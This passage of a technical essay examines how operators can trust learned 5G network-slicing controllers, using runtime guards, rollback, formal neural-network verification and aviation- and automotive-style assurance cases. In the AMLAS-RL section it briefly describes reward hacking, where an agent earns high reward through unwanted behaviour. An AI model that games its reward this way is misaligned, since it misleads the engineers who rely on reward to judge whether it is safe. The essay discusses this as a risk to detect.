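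$$P\left(Z>\frac{10-4.8}{4.42}\right)\approx 12\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\left(Z>\frac{5-4.8}{4.42}\right)\approx 48\%,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Under the stricter limit, approving this action is close to tossing a coin.

An operator could add a safety margin by accepting only predictions well below the limit. The table shows how large this margin would need to be under the same assumptions.

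| Accepted chance of a breach | Margin, ms | Highest acceptable prediction, limit 10 ms | Highest acceptable prediction, limit 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 4.3 | none |
| 5% | 7.3 | 2.7 | none |
| 1% | 10.3 | none | none |

Larger safety margins use more spectrum. The simulated base station can send 18,750 bytes per millisecond, and even the smaller VR packets averaged about 44 kilobytes, so one such packet occupies the whole cell for 2.3 milliseconds. Sending it within 10 milliseconds takes 23% of the cell's capacity. Sending it within 2.7 milliseconds, to keep the chance of a breach at 5%, takes roughly 85%. Even the entire cell could not send it within the 1.3 milliseconds in the last column.

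The real risk may be lower, because the reported error is an average over the whole range and the model may be more accurate near 5 milliseconds than near 50. Nagib and colleagues report that SafeSlice performed almost as well as a version with a perfect predictor, but it did relatively worse when the limit changed, and they suspect prediction error was the cause. The search for a replacement can also increase the risk, because the more allocations the layer considers, the more likely it is to find one that looks safe only because the model has underestimated its latency.

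A guard can instead predict a pessimistic value directly. Lu and colleagues describe a method by Tuerxun and Nakao that estimates KPI quantiles during operation and adjusts the safety margin to the uncertainty, so the margin can be smaller when traffic is more predictable. To estimate a 95th percentile of latency, training penalises each millisecond of underestimation by 0.95 and each millisecond of overestimation by 0.05. The model therefore learns to predict a value that the actual latency should exceed about one time in twenty.

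### Checking again after the action

Predictions can fail however carefully engineers choose the margin, so *SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) also checks the result of each change. The system changes one network setting at a time. A neural network first predicts each slice's throughput and latency, with pessimistic bounds for both. A change passes only if these bounds satisfy every slice's SLA and a logic solver finds no conflict with rules mined from past measurements. A language model helps choose among the candidates, but its choice must pass the same checks.

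After a change, SlicePlanner waits for the network to settle and computes a score from the measured throughput and latency. It keeps the change if the score has improved and every slice meets its SLA. Otherwise it rolls back to the previous setting. If the measurements contradict the mined rules in at least three of the last ten intervals, SlicePlanner rebuilds the rules from newer data.

Al-Chaab and colleagues simulated a cell with 26 devices for 500 control intervals, with a surge in traffic partway through.

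| Controller | Latency violations, broadband | Latency violations, low-latency slice | Cell throughput, Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slices | 38.2% | 41.5% | 47.1 |
| Threshold rules | 22.4% | 28.7% | 48.9 |
| Highest predicted gain, no checks | 16.8% | 19.3% | 51.3 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 13.4% | 52.7 |
| SlicePlanner without rollback | 8.9% | 11.2% | 53.1 |
| SlicePlanner without mined rules | 9.3% | 12.0% | 52.8 |
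| Full SlicePlanner | 5.2% | 6.8% | 53.6 |

For broadband, SlicePlanner had 86% fewer violations than fixed slices and 50% fewer than the learned controller. The paper reports these reductions alongside its over-the-air test, but the figures match the simulation. The rollback and the mined rules each helped, and neither reduced throughput. The study did not apply the same checks to the deep reinforcement learning agent, so it doesn't show how much they would improve a learned policy.

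In the over-the-air test with two commercial 5G devices, SlicePlanner had the least packet loss and jitter (variation in delay) of the controllers tested. The test did not include a reinforcement learning agent. SlicePlanner made a decision every second but waited 10 seconds before evaluating a change. A rollback therefore limits how long a bad action lasts but doesn't prevent it, and an emergency call on Optus's network would have timed out within those 10 seconds.

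Restoring a setting doesn't always restore the service promptly either, as AT&T found in its 2024 outage. Comparing KPIs before and after a change can also mislead. SlicePlanner may keep a harmful change if demand happens to drop during those 10 seconds, or undo a helpful one if demand rises.

### A correct limit, a good model and a fallback

A guard enforces a limit exactly as engineers wrote it, including their mistakes. Nikou and colleagues intended one of their specifications to mean that an antenna never overshoots, or sends its signal too far, and that it eventually achieves high coverage and quality. Their formula is

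$$(\Diamond\,\text{covHigh})\wedge(\Diamond\,\text{quaHigh})\wedge(\Diamond\,\neg\text{osHigh}),$$

where $\Diamond$ means "eventually". An antenna could overshoot all day and still satisfy the last part by stopping for a moment. "Never overshoots" requires $\Box\,\neg\text{osHigh}$, where $\Box$ means "always".

Another of their specifications is too strict. The researchers describe it as preventing signal, coverage and quality from degrading together, but the formula forbids any of the three from degrading at any time. This may be one reason so many states still counted as unsafe with the shield. A shield therefore needs checking too, although it is easier to check than a neural network.

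The guard's model should also be independent of the policy it checks. SafeSlice's latency model and its agent learned from the same simulated data. If those data omit a kind of traffic, the agent may choose badly under that traffic and the model may fail to detect it. The fallback and monitor in a Simplex system need not share the advanced controller's training data, which makes a joint failure less likely. A guard on a single xApp also does not check commands from other xApps that affect the same cell.

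Finally, the guard needs a safe action to fall back on. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that their shield cannot judge an action without a safe baseline. In Nikou and colleagues' system, engineers relax the specification by trial and error when no sequence of actions satisfies it. SafeSlice's published algorithm has no rule for when every allocation breaks a limit, which can happen in its own test. If two 59-kilobyte VR packets arrive together, sending both takes 6.3 milliseconds even with the whole cell's capacity, which exceeds the stricter limit of 5 milliseconds.

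In this case, SlicePlanner's rule is to keep the current settings. But it searches for new settings because service has already deteriorated, so the current ones may be the problem. A pilot's guard can pull the aircraft up, but an overloaded cell has no comparable safe action unless the operator prepares one. For the crane, this could be a fixed share of PRBs reserved for its slice, along with an automatic stop if commands arrive late.

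## The case for proving properties before deployment

A guard works on a live network, so it has to act even when every option is bad. Before the operator switches on the xApp, engineers can also try to prove that it will never leave the crane's slice short of spectrum while commands are waiting. This is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a policy satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set.

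The case for proof starts with the fact that tests only sample the possible inputs. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous decision in one of every million situations. A test of 10,000 decisions would have about a 1% chance of catching one. In use, an xApp that makes four decisions a second would make a dangerous one about every three days, and 1,000 cells running the same xApp would make one about every four minutes. An attacker who can falsify measurements could trigger the mistake without waiting for the situation to arise. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for playing Pong played perfectly in 50 test games but still had a starting position from which it could lose.

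It may be possible to prove properties of a short formula by hand. For example, DeRAN's formula for the low-latency slice implies a minimum share of 2.9% for every combination of concept values, and deriving that minimum is already a small proof. Proving properties of neural networks requires special software.

### Inputs, network and forbidden outputs

A verification tool takes a neural network $N$, a set $P$ of inputs and a set $Q$ of forbidden outputs. It then tries to settle whether

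$$\exists\, x \in P \ \text{ such that } \ N(x) \in Q.$$

For a slicing controller, $P$ might contain every combination of KPIs in which the low-latency buffer holds more than 20 packets, and $Q$ every division that gives the slice fewer than eight PRBs. If an input $x$ in $P$ produces an output in $Q$, it is a counterexample, and engineers can feed it to the controller to reproduce the mistake. If no such input exists, the property holds throughout $P$. The tool may also run out of time without finding an answer.

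A network with two neurons is enough to show how the proof works. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind in learned network controllers. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$

both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ must never exceed 1.5.

The quickest method passes ranges through the network. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because the calculation treats the neurons as independent when they can never both be positive.

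Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack in the bound. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first neuron outputs 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the limit of 1.5 holds.

Splitting the inputs also works here. Cutting each range at 0.5 produces four boxes. When both inputs are in the same half, their difference is at most 0.5 either way, so each neuron outputs at most 0.5 and $y$ is at most 1. When they are in different halves, one neuron is always 0 and the other outputs at most 1, so $y$ is again at most 1. The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, uses a refined version of this method. It bounds the output with a linear function of the inputs, splits any box where the bound is inconclusive, and processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor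 (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026).

Verification can take a lot of computation because the number of cases grows quickly with the number of neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, so 10 neurons have up to 1,024 combinations and 64 neurons have up to $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as a major obstacle. Tools avoid most of the splits by showing that certain neurons never switch within $P$. For instance, if $x_1$ were always above 0.6 and $x_2$ always below 0.4, the example would need no split. Checking a narrow set of inputs on a large network can therefore be easier than checking all inputs on a small one.

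### From collision avoidance to network controllers

The first prominent example came from aviation. The prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used neural networks with 300 neurons each. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a tool that verified safety properties of these networks, which were about ten times as large as any that earlier tools could analyse. The tool splits a neuron into cases only when it has to.

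Such proofs concern one decision at a time, but a collision develops over many. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) addresses this for networks with four inputs and 125 neurons. A network might give different advice between the separate points that make up what looks like an unbroken region of "climb" on a plot. The method therefore divides the possible situations into cells and uses a verifier to find all the advice the network could give in each. It then calculates the highest probability of reaching a dangerous cell.

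To prove anything about a sequence of decisions, engineers need a model of the environment. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) use $T(x_i, x_{i+1})$ to mean that the policy's action in state $x_i$ can lead to state $x_{i+1}$. Bounded model checking starts from a permitted initial state and looks for a violation within $k$ steps. If it finds none, a violation could still occur after step $k$.

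A method called $k$-induction can cover runs of any length. To prove that a policy keeps returning to good states, written $G$, it looks for $k$ consecutive states that are not good:

$$\exists\, x_1,\dots,x_k:\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i,x_{i+1})\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \neg G(x_i).$$

The tool searches for a sequence of $k$ steps without a good state, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, the policy can never go $k$ steps without a good state, however long it runs. If one does exist, it may start from a state that the system never reaches, so the tool tries again with a larger $k$. Each extra step adds another copy of the neural network to the problem.

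Amir and colleagues applied this to Aurora, a learned controller with 30 inputs and 48 neurons that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Eliyahu and colleagues had shown earlier in 2021 that Aurora sometimes slows down when the network is in excellent condition. The new tool proved the weaker property that Aurora always speeds up eventually if those conditions last. With $k = 2$, the proof took a few seconds. A proof that Aurora eventually slows down in poor conditions needed $k = 5$ and took about four and a half hours on a desktop computer.

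Amir and colleagues also used the tool to show that controllers with similar rewards can behave differently, which an operator comparing only rewards would miss. They trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until the copies earned similar rewards. In poor conditions, some copies failed to slow down when their recent measurements varied by a factor of two or more. Whether other copies slowed down depended only on the absolute size of the measurements.

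The most surprising result concerned DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster of machines. Using an earlier verification tool, Eliyahu and colleagues had found a few situations in which DeepRM tried to start a job when no machine was free. Amir and colleagues then proved that these were part of a general pattern: whenever the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM prefers starting the second one to waiting, whatever resources are available.

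Other researchers have applied formal methods to learned systems. Amir and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dethise, Canini and Narodytska that used mixed-integer programming, a general optimization method, to analyse learned controllers. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports a proof about whether users of Decima, another job scheduler, can gain an advantage by misstating their needs.

### Training a controller to be provable

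When a proof fails, engineers get a counterexample and have to retrain the network, which may fail again. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) put the verifier inside the training loop in *C3*, a system they later renamed Canopy. They started from Orca, a learned controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Orca adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit, and can raise or lower the standard method's value by up to a factor of four.

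One property says that the window must not grow when queueing delay has been high, and must not shrink when it has been low. At each training step, the verifier calculates a range that contains every change the network could make under the stated delays. The extra reward is the fraction of this range that the property allows. If the property requires a change of 0 or less and the calculated range is −30 to 10, the extra reward is 30/40 = 0.75. Training then maximises

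$$(1-\lambda)\,R + \lambda\,R_{\text{verifier}},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward. The best results came with $\lambda = 0.25$.

In tests, C3 provably satisfied the high-delay rule at 50% to 66% of steps and the low-delay rule at 62% to 71%. Depending on the rule and the network conditions, this was 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as Orca. A second version was trained for robustness, which required that 5% noise in the measured delay change the window by at most 1%. It met this requirement at 44% to 70% of steps, compared with under 5% for Orca. With C3, the 95th percentile of delay fell by 29% to 78% on links with large buffers, but use of the available bandwidth dropped by 7.5% on highly variable links. Training ran at about a fifth of the usual speed.

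The percentages make these proofs look broader than they are. The verifier checks every delay in the stated range but holds the other inputs, such as throughput and packet loss, at the values observed at that step. It also often found no proof at a third or more of the steps. The controller may still behave correctly at those steps, because the ranges the verifier computes are loose, like the bound of 2 in the two-neuron example. But an operator cannot tell from the percentage which of the unproved steps are dangerous.

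### What current tools can handle

Verification has improved a great deal since ACAS Xu. Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools from eleven teams, with alpha-beta-CROWN in first place. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams. The 2026 problems ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters. Each set of questions has a total time limit of six hours.

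The size of VGG-16 is a misleading guide to control. Image classifiers are typically checked for whether tiny changes to one image can alter the answer, but an operator wants to know how a controller behaves across all the traffic it may meet, which is a far larger set of inputs.

### A slicing controller under verification

In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) asked this wider question about CMARS, a deep reinforcement learning controller that decides how many blocks of radio spectrum a slice receives. This is the closest published case to the slicing xApp. CMARS's 19 inputs include recent SLA violations, signal quality and demand from other slices. The researchers tested versions with two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons and either 15 or 30 possible allocations.

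They checked three properties:

| Property | What must not happen |
|---|---|
| Contention | Demand from other slices rises, and this slice gets many more blocks |
| Channel quality | The slice's signal gets worse, and it gets many fewer blocks |
| Robustness | All inputs change slightly, and the allocation changes by many blocks |

Each compares two decisions of the same policy $\pi$. Robustness, for example, requires

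$$|\pi(x+s)-\pi(x)| \le d \quad\text{for all } x \in X \text{ and all } |s_i| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ was 1% of each input's range. The verifier therefore works on two linked copies of the network. It takes every pair of allocations that are too far apart and checks whether one small change could lead from the first to the second. For robustness with 30 allocations, this makes 210 pairs. The researchers allowed ten minutes for each, so one tool needs at most 35 hours.

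A mixed-integer solver settled every pair for the versions with two hidden layers, but ran out of time on some pairs for the versions with three. It proved many pairs impossible. But a single possible pair violates the property, and both versions with two hidden layers failed on robustness. In one case, changing the inputs by 0.1% raised the allocation from 3 blocks to 29. The cell was almost idle, so the jump might have done no harm beyond wasting spectrum. In a more worrying case, a slice with half-full queues and recent SLA violations went from 9 blocks to 1.

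Extending this to the slicing xApp would be hard. CMARS picks one number for one slice, while the xApp has 35,802 possible actions and up to 640 million pairs of them. A property about bitrates and buffers would also have to cover the xApp's autoencoder, not just the agent, because the agent's nine inputs don't represent bitrates or buffers.

In *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification*, Metere, Ye and colleagues (2024) modelled an xApp that saves energy by putting idle cells on standby. Their model has three cells and nine users who switch on and off at random. They used a tool called PRISM to calculate quantities such as the probability that a user finds no service, and they argue that engineers should do this analysis before writing an xApp. The policy in the model is a short list of handwritten rules, so the results do not apply to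 a trained network.

In *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) considered exact methods too slow to run beside the slicing xApp and trained decision trees to predict a user's slice from that user's KPIs. A wrong prediction may mean that traffic has drifted or that the agent is treating a slice unusually. The trees were right 82% of the time for the high-throughput agent and 91% for the low-latency agent. At 82%, checking one user four times a second would produce about 43 wrong predictions a minute, too many for engineers to investigate. They describe the method as a consistency check without formal guarantees.

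No neural policy for handover seems to have been verified. The only O-RAN study that Lu and colleagues list under formal verification is by Metere and colleagues, and they confirm that direct verification of neural xApps lags behind verification of simplified models.

### Whether the property captures safety

A proof establishes only what its formula states, which may be less than the property's name suggests. Amir and colleagues describe poor network conditions as high delay and heavy packet loss, but in the formula for Aurora's "poor conditions" property, delay stays close to its minimum while data leaves the sender at least twice as fast as it arrives. These conditions fit a network that drops packets as soon as it is full. If the network stored packets in long queues, delay would rise and the proof would not apply.

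The tolerance in a formula matters just as much. With 30 allocations, Zangooei and colleagues allowed changes of up to half the spectrum, so a controller that went from 3 blocks to 18 because of measurement noise would satisfy the property. They also point out that a controller that always gives the same answer satisfies such properties. For example, a controller that always gave a slice one block would count as robust, even though it would be useless.

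A property closer to safety would be that the crane's slice never gets fewer than eight PRBs while it has data waiting. Verifiers can check this because it concerns a single decision, but a guard can also check it with one comparison, regardless of the neural network's size. Proof is therefore most useful for properties that a simple guard cannot check by looking at one action, such as how the policy would have responded to slightly different measurements.

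Supporters of verification can answer that an incomplete list of properties is still useful. The drop from 9 blocks to 1 is a fault by any reasonable standard of safety, and an operator who knows about it can add the case to the training data or keep the controller out of service. Engineers can also add a property whenever an incident reveals one they had missed.

### Whether the proof matches the network

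Proofs about many steps depend on assumptions about the environment, and those assumptions can be narrow. Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the quality of each four-second piece of a video, should lower the quality when downloads are slow. Amir and colleagues proved a version of this in about 20 minutes. They assumed that every piece takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download and that this time is the same throughout the download history, and they checked times in steps of 0.1 seconds. The proof doesn't cover a viewer whose downloads alternate between 5 and 9 seconds.

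Zangooei and colleagues avoid the need for a traffic model by proving properties of single decisions over whole ranges of inputs, regardless of how the network reached a given state. However, the verifier may report counterexamples that could never occur, which engineers have to recognise and exclude.

For Pensieve, the tools settled most questions when each input could vary over the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but left more of them open at 100%. Six of Pensieve's 25 inputs stay fixed because they list the available qualities. For the other 19, the middle 80% of every range covers only $0.8^{19}$, or about 1.4%, of the full set of combinations, and the middle 60% covers 0.006%. The excluded combinations include extremes, such as an empty buffer or a connection that has almost stopped, where a wrong decision does the most harm. Even so, because the input space is continuous, 1.4% of it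 contains infinitely many situations, while any test run covers a finite number.

Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a controller calculates with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules in 2026 because a tolerance for rounding could let a proof and a counterexample to the same property both count as correct. Rounding matters only when an output is extremely close to a limit, and engineers can allow for it by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

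### A new proof for every new policy

A proof applies to one set of weights, so retraining the xApp can invalidate it, while a guard keeps working. Zangooei and colleagues checked Pensieve at several points during training and found that some properties that held at one point failed after further training. Yang and colleagues saw a similar trend in Orca, whose agreement with the delay rules fell as its reward rose. An operator who retrains for more throughput could therefore lose a proven property without any sign of it in the reward.

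A policy that changes can be verified again, which takes computer time but little human work because the properties stay the same. For a controller of CMARS's size, the 35-hour limit for the largest set of questions is in the same range as the 10 to 15 hours that Fiandrino and colleagues needed to train a slicing agent. Lu and colleagues associate formal verification with offline work and the non-real-time RIC, so verification could happen before a new policy reaches the near-real-time RIC. Researchers are also trying to avoid repeating the whole verification each time, as in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). None of this would help with a policy that keeps learning while it runs the network, because its weights would change before the verifier could finish.

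Engineers can also make verification easier by using a smaller network. Zangooei and colleagues trained Pensieve in two sizes, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters. The two earned almost the same reward, but verification left about 45% fewer questions unanswered for the smaller one. The operator can run a guard only in the regions where questions remain open.

Someone still has to decide which properties to prove, over what ranges, and under what assumptions about traffic, because the verifier does not check these choices. If a stadium opens beside the cell and pushes demand beyond the stated ranges, the proof remains correct but no longer covers the network the operator is running.

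## The case for a structured safety argument, as in aviation and cars

Aviation and car engineers write down and defend the assumptions behind a safety claim in an assurance case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They usually call it a safety case if it covers only safety.

A structured safety argument is worth writing because every technique for justifying trust in the slicing xApp depends on something it cannot check. A proof that the crane's slice always gets eight PRBs does not show that eight are enough, and a guard on one xApp does not stop another from changing how the PRBs are divided. Adding techniques doesn't close these gaps unless somebody looks for them. The way to look is to start from the harm and ask what could injure someone near the crane, how the xApp could contribute to it, and what evidence there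 is that it won't.

The Optus outage came from this kind of gap. An assurance case for the firewall upgrade would have needed a claim that emergency calls reroute the way ordinary calls do, and someone would have had to look for evidence for it.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case begins with a top claim, such as "the xApp is acceptably safe for controlling this cell while the crane is working". Engineers break this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a proof, a test result or a record of past operation. At every step they explain why the narrower claims are together sufficient to support the broader one. Engineers in many industries draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has different symbols for claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions.

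One narrow claim could be that the guard never passes a command that gives the crane's slice fewer than eight PRBs. The evidence could be a test of the guard on all 35,802 commands the xApp can issue. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim or its evidence. For example, the guard might restart with its minimum set to zero, or protect the wrong slice after someone renumbers the slices. For each defeater, engineers have to answer it with more evidence, change the design, or record the doubt in the safety case.

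Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a version of the method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It also draws on confirmation theory, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains. Confirmation theory measures how strongly evidence $E$ favours a claim $C$ over its opposite. A simple measure is the ratio

$$\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}.$$

Suppose a safe xApp would get through a day of ordinary traffic 99% of the time, and an unsafe one 90% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, so a successful day is almost no evidence that an xApp is safe. If a safe xApp would also get through a simulated stadium rush 99% of the time, but an unsafe one only 5% of the time, the ratio is about 20.

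### The operating domain

A safety claim holds only under stated conditions, which the European aviation regulator, EASA, calls the operational domain. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA also expects each component that contains a learned model to have an operational *design* domain, which describes the conditions in finer detail. Developers use it to decide which training data to collect and what to monitor in use.

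EASA allows the ranges that define a domain to depend on one another, and a radio cell would need this. If a domain permits up to 40 users and, separately, any usable signal strength, it includes a cell in which all 40 users have the weakest usable signal, and no controller could serve that cell well. An operator might instead permit 40 users with good signals or ten with poor ones. The domain would also have to state how old the measurements may be and which other xApps may control the same cell. If demand later moves outside the domain, a monitor can detect this and switch to a fixed division of PRBs.

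### The AMLAS stages

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, develops the safety case alongside the learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the argument. Its running example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images.

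In the first step, scoping, engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and derive what the component must do, without yet mentioning machine learning. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The requirement can be less strict if another sensor or a human could catch a mistake. Engineers then turn the requirement into one they can measure on a neural network. In this example, each box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

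The next stage concerns data, which must be relevant to the place of use, accurate, balanced, and complete enough to cover the operating domain. Developers then train the model and record their design choices. Verification follows, using data kept apart from the training data. In the final stage, deployment, engineers test the model inside the full system and plan for its errors. A failure at any stage can send the work back to an earlier one.

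AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. If a car needs to detect pedestrians from 80 metres but the requirement is set at 50, developers could make a sound case for 50 metres without discovering the error. Hawkins and colleagues therefore explicitly record the assumption that these requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole car has to support it.

### A reward and an environment in place of a dataset

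AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn offline from labelled examples, which the slicing xApp does not have. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, as AMLAS-RL.

Nobody can label a single division of PRBs as correct, because its effect depends on the divisions that follow. Safety requirements for a learned controller must therefore apply to sequences of decisions. When the controller runs the whole system, they are largely the same as the system's requirements. The data stage changes most, because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply the four data properties to the simulator and the training procedure. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating domain (completeness),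 and give the agent inputs like those of the deployed system (relevance). Training must return to important situations often enough (balance).

This stage produces three plans instead of three datasets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it. The developers must also record the reward function and watch for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. A high reward shows only that the agent is learning something. After deployment, the error log must contain whole sequences, since the last action before a failure may not have caused it.

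Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle with enough energy for 250 time steps. It had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
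| Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking, based on 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every general test but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues sent it back to the planning stage. This result supports using a separate verification team, because the developers' tests had given no reason to stop.

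However, these passes are weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 60%, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes, and it had 602. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test result is an average, and the average can be 16 steps even if many missions have 30. The reward didn't include the limit either. It subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.1 for each step in a zone, so the penalty for the 21st step was the same as for the first.

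### How long a test has to be

The same problem is more severe for rare failures. If each decision fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent decisions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A test of $n$ decisions with no failures therefore bounds the failure rate at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show that an xApp fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions, engineers need about 300,000 decisions without a failure. At one decision every 500 milliseconds, that takes 42 hours. If one failure occurs, they need about 474,000 decisions in total, or 66 hours.

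A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 decisions still allows 1.7 failures a day in each cell. The experiments on readable policies were shorter. DeRAN's five runs of 10,000 decisions could not have ruled out ten failures a day, even if none had occurred. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in some period takes about three such periods of testing without a failure. A limit of one failure a year would therefore take about three years to test, and every retrained policy would need a new test. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take over 340,000 years to show by testing alone.

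These figures also assume that decisions are independent, but successive decisions in a radio cell are not. If traffic and signal quality stay much the same for a minute, the 120 decisions in that minute may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, each minute counts as one trial, and 300,000 trials take 208 days. Testing 100 cells at once would reduce this to about two days, but only if conditions differ between the cells.

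A test with no failures also bounds the failure rate only for the mix of situations it contains. If the crane's signal is blocked 1% of the time, a test of 300,000 decisions contains about 3,000 with a blocked signal. The bound for that situation is therefore 1 in 1,000, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound. Targeted tests like those near the obstacle are a better use of the time, but only for situations someone has thought of.

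### What aviation asks of a learned component

Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for those with no effect on safety. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially accept components trained on labelled data only below levels A and B, and components trained on unlabelled data only at level D. The guidance did not cover reinforcement learning and applied only to models frozen at the time of approval.

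EASA wants any safety-related learned system to be explainable, but what this means depends on who needs the explanation.

| Who needs it | What for | Counterpart for a slicing xApp |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | To find errors and the limits of the model | The input layout that misled the video controller |
| Certification authorities | To approve and oversee the system | Evidence on how the policy acts across its operating domain |
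| Pilots and air traffic controllers | To anticipate and understand decisions in time to respond | A warning to network staff that the policy is behaving unusually |
| Accident investigators and maintenance staff | To establish what the system did | Recorded measurements and commands |

Pilots need short explanations in operational terms, while the other groups want details about how the model works internally. A list of feature scores might suit a developer but be useless to a pilot.

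In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. An xApp that acts twice a second without approval would fall into this category. Formal rules are further behind. EASA's first proposal, published in November 2025 partly in response to the EU's AI Act, covers systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the comment period had closed but the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation.

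The proposal rules out learning during operation. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, reports EASA's statement that models must learn offline and that updates must go through a controlled and documented process. Under such rules, an xApp could still receive a retrained policy, but it would be a new version and would need new evidence.

Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on it since 2019. Slides by the two organizations (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE listed the draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

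The closest aviation counterpart to the slicing xApp is an air traffic control agent, also trained with PPO. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* plans an assurance case for a hypothetical trial over London, in which the agent recommends turns and altitude changes and a human controller decides whether to pass them on. The policy stays frozen during the trial. The case study identifies the reward function as a particular danger because if it gives too little weight to a rare but critical situation, the agent will get that situation wrong every time, and explanations of individual decisions may not reveal the error. It also warns that people who only supervise automation gradually lose track of the traffic, so a controller may be slow to notice a bad recommendation.

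### Road vehicles and medical devices

The main document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 as *Road vehicles* (2024). It supplements two older standards, one on faults in electronics and one on systems that work as designed but are inadequately designed. Its development process begins with the assurance argument, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes, and later work on requirements, data and models supplies the evidence. ISO's summary of this process does not list explanations separately, though developers could offer them as evidence. All About Industries reports that safety work has to continue after the car goes on sale.

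*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into measurable targets for the learned component. There is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Operators would face the same difficulty with the slicing xApp, because a port may know how many accidents it can tolerate but not how to turn that number into a maximum delay for a slice.

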